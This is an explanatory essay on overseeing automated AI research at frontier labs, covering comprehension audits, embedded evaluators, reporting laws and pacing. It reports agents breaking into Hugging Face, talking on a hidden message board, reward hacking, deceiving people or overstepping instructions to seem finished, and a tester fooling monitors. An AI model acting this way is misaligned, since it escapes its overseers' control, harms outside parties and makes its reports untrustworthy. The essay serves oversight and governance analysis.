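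The exemption for model behaviour is a bigger limitation. The researcher at the invented lab could pass by explaining every line of her penalty on long reasoning, without knowing why the model has stopped writing down its intention to cheat. An audit could still show that she never looked for this, and that finding might be more useful than her explanation.

### How many audits are enough?

If a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, a lab needs at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) audits. For a failure rate of 25 percent this is just over 16, so the lab needs 17, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest number for a quarter. They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours each. At that price, the formula gives:

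| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 99 percent chance of finding one | Auditors' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | About 770 |
| 10% | 44 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 90 | About 4,100 |
| 1% | 459 | About 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | About 209,000 |

The invented lab's eight reviewers have about 3,800 working hours in a quarter, so 17 audits would take a fifth of their time. The 4,603 audits in the last row would take them 14 years. There would also be too few contributions to audit, since ten researchers with one idea a day produce about 2,500 a year.

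Random audits can therefore reveal that a large part of a lab no longer understands its own work, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed them for, but they would rarely catch a single dangerous contribution. If one of the 630 contributions a lab produces in a quarter is dangerous, 17 random audits have a 2.7 percent chance of including it. Auditors can improve the odds by following warning signs, but only if the dangerous work looks unusual. Even if they audit it, the team behind it might understand it well and pass.

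The formula assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors catch only half of those teams, the lab needs 35 audits instead of 17. If one team in 17 fails, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 29 percent. That failure is a good reason to do more audits, but the rate is too uncertain to compare reliably from one quarter to the next.

### Objections

The time required from the lab is less of an obstacle than the auditors' hours suggest. The pilot would take about 150 hours of staff time, or about seven hours per audit, mostly for four people to attend a meeting. This excludes the work of giving the auditors access and training. It may be harder to find enough auditors who know frontier research well and do not depend on the lab for income. Bodkin and colleagues accept that few such auditors exist, and would eventually like governments to require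 audits by accredited outsiders.

Teams might also cram or cheat. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions that a rehearsed team could not predict, and records from the time of the work. Shen and Tamkin's early trials support the case for a live meeting. In the first trial, 35 percent of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter instructions. They solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

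Another worry is that engineers will become scapegoats for work their managers told them to hand over to agents. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective, that an executive must put a failure right, and that the company must not discipline anyone for a bad result or count it in a performance review. This would be hard to maintain in practice, because even if the company keeps a failure out of someone's file, colleagues whose release is on hold will know whose answers caused the delay. Some pressure may even be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

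The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier lab. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would work full time for three months, and a failure would not stop any work. Bodkin and colleagues want the two to grade separately and agree at least 90 percent of the time. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect ignorance. A lab could find out fairly easily by giving a few volunteers one day to study another team's contribution and then auditing them on it, since the audit is too easy if they pass.

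## What can outside evaluators and governments check?

Outsiders have less reason than a lab's own staff to be lenient when they check its claims, but they check rarely. Under the EU's code of practice, developers consider every six months whether to update the safety reports on their most capable models. In that time, the invented lab starts about 180,000 runs and releases about three models. Evaluators who test each model just before release would see those three models and almost nothing of how the lab made them.

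### Testing the final model

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it through an API. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about its main safety claims. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up, which METR published on 26 June. The next day, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about agents in the company's research environment, and within weeks Sol and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face.

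OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve routine hacking tests. OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this incident to argue that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies, with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. First, some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, when a model might, for example, tamper with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than usual.

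Apollo is right about the timing, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. But Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in its conclusion. It is also less clear that an evaluator inside the company would have prevented the break-in. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board a month before the June alert. On-call staff traced the alert to the same message board and decided that the test could continue. These people already had an employee's access. An outsider might have been more suspicious, or might have trusted the staff who knew the system.

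Access to training records would also have helped. OpenAI found that some models had received rewards during training after using methods it had not intended. A test of the finished model might show that it uses such methods, but an evaluator needs the training records to learn why and to check whether the next model is learning to do the same. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly objects to saying the agents had "gone rogue", because this hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible.

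Even a test of the final model can miss what the public gets. After OpenAI dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that outside testers it had arranged confirmed the fix, but the public had only the company's word for that.

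### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month.

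Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that the team has six researchers. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

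OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |
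| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that its tests and monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a test of the monitors may follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce says that none of this amounts to the access an employee has. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI's own models can read those messages once staff start using the models, so some of the systems under assessment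 already have access that the assessors lack.

The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That would discourage an employee worried about their manager's decision. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

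Like the invented lab's eight reviewers, six evaluators cannot read 1,000 runs a day. Apollo Research proposes testing claims about the whole process instead. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests find no tendency to do so, models never attempted it during internal deployment, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind such subversion. The November pilot will examine all four, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

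This is a good use of a small team, because a single clear counterexample can refute the first or third claim. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the claim is true. The invented lab would start about 120,000 runs during Apollo's four months, and the evaluators would depend on software to choose which to read. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have no influence on decisions about development.

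### What METR found at four companies

The best evidence for deeper access comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR wanted to find out whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them.

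METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR based its assessment on benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and a collection of incidents, some of which companies had reported privately. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to seem to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term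 power.

The third part examined monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But nobody monitored the researcher's private notes, whereas a model has to do much of its planning in reasoning that a monitor can read. METR thinks a monitor that read the notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Testing a finished model through an API could not have revealed the weakness or why current models would struggle to exploit it.

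OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the July break-in was not quite a rogue deployment. But it shows how much METR's reassuring finding depends on "active investigation", because staff looked into the alert in June and let the test continue.

METR thinks assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing each model at release. That suits the invented lab, where one assessment could cover the launch rules, the monitors and the handling of alerts for every run. But careful assessments are slow. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. They published this on 5 November, 113 days later. The invented lab would have started 113,000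 more runs by then.

### How much should stay secret?

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A description of a weak monitor could help attackers, and details of computing and training are valuable to competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because everyone would have less time for review if competitors moved faster.

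Access also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases of recent models going beyond a test's intended boundaries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, which are reasonable if they have a fixed end date.

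The argument against secrecy is that it prevents the public from checking the evaluators' reasoning. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting it, as well as its honesty.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust would be misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but it does not address Gyges's point about authority.

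OpenAI's terms are a partial compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's full findings, including those on internal-only models that it may not publish, go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in, it would report the problem to the board but could not publish it.

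### What the law requires, and when

Governments can demand some of what companies will not publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and the EU's voluntary code of practice both set reporting duties for the largest developers. Different events trigger them:

| Trigger | California's act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Public report on each new or substantially modified model | Report to the AI Office, normally before release |
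| Change in a model or its use | No separate duty until the developer releases the modified model | Update the report if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| Calendar | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule; yearly review of the safety framework | Update the report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
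| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's quarterly summary is the most relevant of these for experiments, because it concerns models that the public may never see. The developer sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see it. The developer's published framework must also explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But each quarterly summary from the invented lab would cover about 90,000 runs, and the act requires a summary only of assessments the developer has made, so a lab that does few assessments would have little to report.

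The incident rule is faster but narrow. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue over whether the rule covers the July break-in, which happened during a hacking test, though the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on another company.

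OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company applies these rules. OpenAI might have to update a report if, for example, further training materially changes a model's capabilities. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's rules for related models, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The invented lab releases a model every two months, so if each is more capable than the last, the third exception would apply about half the time. The new model would come with its own report, but neither report has to describe the tens of thousands of runs in between.

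OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Under the framework, it "may" ask outside experts for input. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would make independent verification mandatory, and Singh reports that OpenAI supports that provision. This requirement would partly answer Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer end outside scrutiny whenever it liked.

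### Figures that a lab could report all the time

A regulator could get more frequent information without more reports if developers published a few figures every week. Percentages and response times reveal much less about a company's research than totals do:

| Measure | What it would show | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a working monitor, by how dangerous the model is | Whether the riskiest work goes unwatched | The public |
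| Median and longest time from a serious alert to a stop or an all-clear | Whether people respond in time | The public |
| Share of winning variants that somebody reviewed before others built on them | Whether research has outrun review | The public |
| Number of runs and the computing they used | How much work needs oversight | Evaluators and regulators |
| Descriptions of alerts | What models are doing wrong | Evaluators at once; the public after a fix |

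Labs could add results from comprehension audits or from the measures that Chan and colleagues propose. Companies may also be less protective of their information than they sound. OpenAI has already disclosed its 30-minute limit for alerts and the cost of its monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that in November OpenAI also released data on its models' perplexity (how well they predict text) over time.

The breakdown by danger is essential because even if the invented lab monitored 97 percent of its runs, 30 runs a day would go unmonitored, and the July break-in came from unmonitored work of this kind. Labs will also be tempted to raise the percentage by changing what they count. A lab that counts a search of 100 runs as one reviewed item can report excellent coverage without doing any more review.

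Outsiders could verify the figures without reading the research. Each night, the invented lab's software could compute a *hash* of the day's run log and send it to an evaluator. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the log, and it reveals nothing about the runs. Every six months, the evaluator would pick 300 of the 180,000 runs at random, check that their log entries match the hashes, and look up whether each run had a monitor. If 1 percent of runs had no monitor, the evaluator would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At five minutes per run, the check would take 25 hours.

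The hash cannot reveal a run that the lab never logged. To look for missing runs, the evaluator could compare the total chip-hours in the log with the data centre's own total. The lab would have to show that figure to the evaluator, but to nobody else.

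## Should experiments wait for review?

Outside evaluators can check a lab's logs only after the experiments have run. To review experiments before they run, a lab has to make them wait, and the invented lab would have to hold back 960 of the 1,000 runs it starts each day. Researchers and AI companies disagree about which experiments should wait and whether the reviewer has to be a person.

### Approve first, automate, or slow down in places

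The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, produced a statement in Beijing in 2024. Its central rule is that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval" (quoted in Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

Making every experiment wait for review has several advantages. Nobody has to rate a run's risk before it starts, which OpenAI got wrong in July. Reviewing first could prevent harm that a later review cannot undo, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and can catch a flaw in the first experiment before it spreads to the 96 that might build on it. A person who approves every step also has a better chance of understanding the next one. Bodkin and colleagues care most about this understanding, and their comprehension audits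 would halt work that people don't understand.

It is less clear what a person has to approve. If someone at the invented lab approves an automated pipeline on Monday, everything its agents do that week arguably has explicit human approval. If every run needs its own approval, the lab is again limited to 40 runs a day.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want AI to do much more of the checking. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It considers this crucial because its safeguards could then improve along with its models. Anthropic expects people and AI systems to work together to build tools for verifying AI's results. Neither company proposes removing people from the process entirely. The best argument for more AI checking is that it lets people oversee more runs. With a single monitor, 40 human decisions can cover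 about 2,060 runs, and the monitor works at night. Waiting for review also delays safety research. But if the monitor shares a blind spot with the agents it watches, adding more copies of it won't help.

The remaining option is to slow down only where the risk is highest. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down during what he considers the most dangerous period.

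Slowing down only where there is danger would cause the least delay, if labs knew where the danger was. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to one version of this approach, in which a company halts only when auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Both objections are serious, but they apply less to slowing runs based on simple facts, such as whether a run can reach the internet, because those facts don't depend on a forecast.

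### What 25 researchers said

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss automated AI research, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

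Participants were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One former employee of a frontier company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A forecaster said that the more precisely someone defines a line, the less it has to do with the risk. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits.

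The paper's abstract reports that 17 of 25 people expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. But the results section reports that, of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected this and only a fifth expected public release. The lower figure seems safer because it leaves out unclear answers.

These interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and Claude sorted many of the answers into categories. All the interviews took place before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

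### Ways of slowing down

AI companies now call deliberate slowing "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the word means or how it would work in practice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described some mechanisms, the simplest of which is a *pause* that stops all work on more capable models. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing this by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

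A *compute limit* lets research continue with fewer chips. One proposal reserves at least 70 percent of a company's computing for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Since a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish nearly everything it did with the safety share. Competitors could then read any capability research done with that share, so the company would have less reason to do it.

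Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The company in their example starts at 64 percent. The same cut would leave the invented lab with enough chips for about 234 runs a day of the same size, which is still almost six times what its reviewers can read. The lab could also get back to 1,000 by making each run smaller. So a compute limit slows capabilities more reliably than it reduces the number of decisions.

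The source of the computing used for safety may also matter. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a lab can take this computing from customers or from capability research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, taking computing from customers early on cuts it to 51 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. This challenges the assumption that safety requires delay, but the result depends on how much extra computing improves safety, which nobody has measured well.

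A *deployment delay* makes a company wait before it uses a new model for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months, and Amodei wants the law to start with 60 to 90 days. The public could then get a model before it helps build its successor. A delay also slows progress most when models improve fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object. But a delay is hard to enforce because, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. Enforcement therefore requires audited accounts of how the company uses its chips.

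### A quota for the invented lab

A *review quota* limits the number of experiments to what the reviewers can handle. The invented lab sets its quota at 36 decisions a day, which keeps the average wait to a quarter of a working day.

The number of runs this allows depends on what needs a decision. Suppose each of the ten researchers runs one search a day and the lab uses its single monitor, which raises 19.4 alerts per 1,000 runs. If a person reviews ten ideas and ten winners, 16 decisions remain for alerts, enough for about 825 runs (16 / 0.0194). The table compares this with stricter rules:

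| What needs a person's decision | Runs allowed a day | Runs cut | Gain each search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each idea, winner and alert | 825 | 175 | 97% |
| Each version of the grader (a new one every ten runs), winner and alert | 218 | 782 | 76% |
| Each run, winner and alert | 25 | 975 | 28% |

The last column assumes that the lab makes all ten searches smaller, that the quality of the settings follows a bell curve, and that the tests measure it perfectly. Under these assumptions, the best of 100 settings is about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 82 is about 2.4. Losing 175 runs a day therefore makes the best setting from each search only slightly worse.

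The quota slows agents much more when each experiment builds on the last. If every step needs approval, each 30-minute experiment also requires a wait of nearly two hours for review, and reviewers work only part of the day, so the agent completes about three steps a day instead of 48. Agents that keep rewriting their graders would lose most of their runs, while an ordinary search over a penalty and a learning rate would barely be affected. That difference seems appropriate, because a reviewer can understand the ordinary search in advance.

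A quota also tightens automatically when more runs go bad, while a compute limit stays the same. If bad runs rose from 1 to 10 percent, the monitor would raise 104 alerts per 1,000 runs, and the limit in the first row would fall from 825 runs to about 154.

The lab could cheat in an obvious way by reviewing faster. If reviewers spent 45 minutes on each decision instead of 90, they could make 80 a day, and the same rule would allow nearly 2,900 runs. The lab should therefore test whether its reviewers catch planted bad runs before it raises the quota. It should also reserve some decisions for safety research, which often needs the most dangerous models and would otherwise lose out to easier work. OpenAI similarly gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its more secure systems in August.

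### What OpenAI and Anthropic have tried

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing development at that point. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

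OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after the agent in training reached an outside chatbot. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

Pauses this short do little to reduce a backlog. In two weeks, the invented lab's reviewers could review 400 runs, less than half of what the lab starts in a day. OpenAI spent the August pause making its research environments more secure and extending its monitoring. That was a better use of the time than reviewing a backlog, because those improvements still help after work resumes.

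Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, from November to January for its next generation of models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve future ones.

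Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a pause that was only for show. Audited figures on computing use would be better evidence than either comment.

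### Where the two to three days come from

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The forecasters use the model to project when AI will reach various milestones with and without a given measure, then compare the dates. They report a median because the results vary widely with the assumptions.

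The estimate depends most on the assumption that research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so in January it should start with a better recipe than it had in November. This is estimated to recover about 94 percent of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

The figure measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be. It therefore omits any benefit from using the six weeks to protect the company's model from theft. Transferring staff is also a separate step, and it could slow research more than the delay does.

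Reviewers would struggle to keep up if research continued. In six weeks, reviewers at the hypothetical lab could make 1,200 decisions, while the lab would start 30,000 more runs.

The 14-day wait looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept waiting 14 days while AI was taking over its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. A wait has a larger effect than a single late start because it applies again to each new model. But Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement, and a company could decide that most of its updates do not advance the frontier.

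Two weeks would also give the invented lab's reviewers 600 working hours, six times as many as they spend on a variant that staff are about to use. They could examine the new model properly before it started writing code for the next one.

### When can work start again?

Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Its own six-week delay of its latest frontier model only partly meets that standard. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In that statement, he gives a date and leaves the decision to the company, but doesn't specify what progress would be enough.

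OpenAI was no more specific in August, when it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it started its largest run. Its 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. This is close to circular, because OpenAI also decides which safeguards meet the standard.

Some critics point out that companies' safety policies often define how much danger should stop work, but rarely how much protection should let it restart. Computer security is a partial exception, since the think tank RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights. Companies can also change a stopping rule before it is needed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February.

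The invented lab could write its restart conditions before it needs them. It loses 1,000 runs for each day of a pause, so without written conditions, impatience will probably have a large influence on when it restarts. Suppose it pauses all runs with tools because the monitor missed a cheat. It could require the repaired monitor to catch 29 out of 29 planted runs that its engineers have never seen. A monitor that catches only 90 percent of such runs would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If the repaired monitor misses one, the engineers have to repair it again and test it on 29 new runs. Reviewers would also have to clear every open alert, and someone who doesn't need the runs would make the final decision.

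### Slowing down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might each prefer that both slow down. But if its rival slows, a company can gain customers and staff by carrying on, and if its rival carries on, it falls behind by slowing. Each is therefore tempted to race whatever the other does. Altman said after the July break-in that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

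Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in the lead. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". The later delay is some evidence against his view, but it was a small sacrifice and shows little about whether Anthropic would make a large one.

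Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of two to three days. A late model can cost a company six weeks of sales while hardly slowing its research. If that is the case here, Anthropic is losing sales for very little delay in the dangers it worries about. It would also suggest that companies could take a few weeks for security work without falling far behind in research.

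The argument about China is different, because no American law could make Chinese companies slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can go slower because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage matters more as AI takes over more research. Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and it doesn't help an American company worried about its American competitors. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

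A common rule could remove some of the incentive to race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just case-by-case decisions. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds. Under the plan, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Developers would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

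The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what evidence would pass the check, and companies could easily agree to shared rules while both are undefined. Perplexity is hard to dispute if everyone measures it on the same text, but it mostly reflects pretraining, and a model can learn to hack or deceive in later training without getting much better at predicting text. The invented lab's 1,000 daily runs could all stay below a perplexity threshold while one of them taught a model to hide its cheating.
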